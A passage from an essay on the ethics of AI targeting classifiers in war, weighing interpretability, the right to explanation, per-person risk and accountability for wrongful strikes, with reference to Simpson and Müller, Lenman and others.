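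The victims' families may learn little whether the model is interpretable or a black box, because an interpretable model helps outsiders only if the military lets them examine it. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, Israel has provided little information about the workings of the AI systems that help it generate targets in Gaza. The Pentagon has also not released its findings on the Minab school.

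In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject a general right to explanations of algorithmic decisions. They argue that such a right would usually be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to achieve what its supporters want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but consider these cases too rare to support a right. In war, such an explanation would be most valuable to a reviewer before the strike, when it could still save the passengers. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) also doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

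Simpson and Müller argue that civilians themselves would have reason to accept the system with the lower risk. They compare the choice to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers still benefit if a collapse is less likely to drown them than the floods were. Civilians who don't know which vehicle a weapon will strike have the same reason to prefer a false positive rate of 2 per cent to one of 3 per cent.

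This argument holds only if the risk falls for each person, not just in total. Simpson and Müller discuss philosopher James Lenman's example of 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000, and those people have good reason to reject it. A black box could likewise make fewer mistakes overall but concentrate them on a type of minibus common in one district. To rule this out, the ministry would need separate error rates for different vehicles and areas. Civilians would also need reason to believe these figures, since the ministry that wants the weapon may have produced them. Independent testers could check the figures even if they couldn't interpret the model.

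A ministry can both lower the risk beforehand and give the families an answer afterwards. It can use the classifier that causes fewer wrongful strikes, store what the sensors detected, and record who approved the weapon, on what evidence and for which conditions. Beyond this, the interpretable model would mainly help a court show that a particular person knew about a particular flaw. Kwik and Van Engers concede that better performance could save more lives, and call for more discussion of the right balance. But with equally good review, the interpretable model in the small-gap case would cause more wrongful strikes, and easier prosecutions do not justify the additional deaths.
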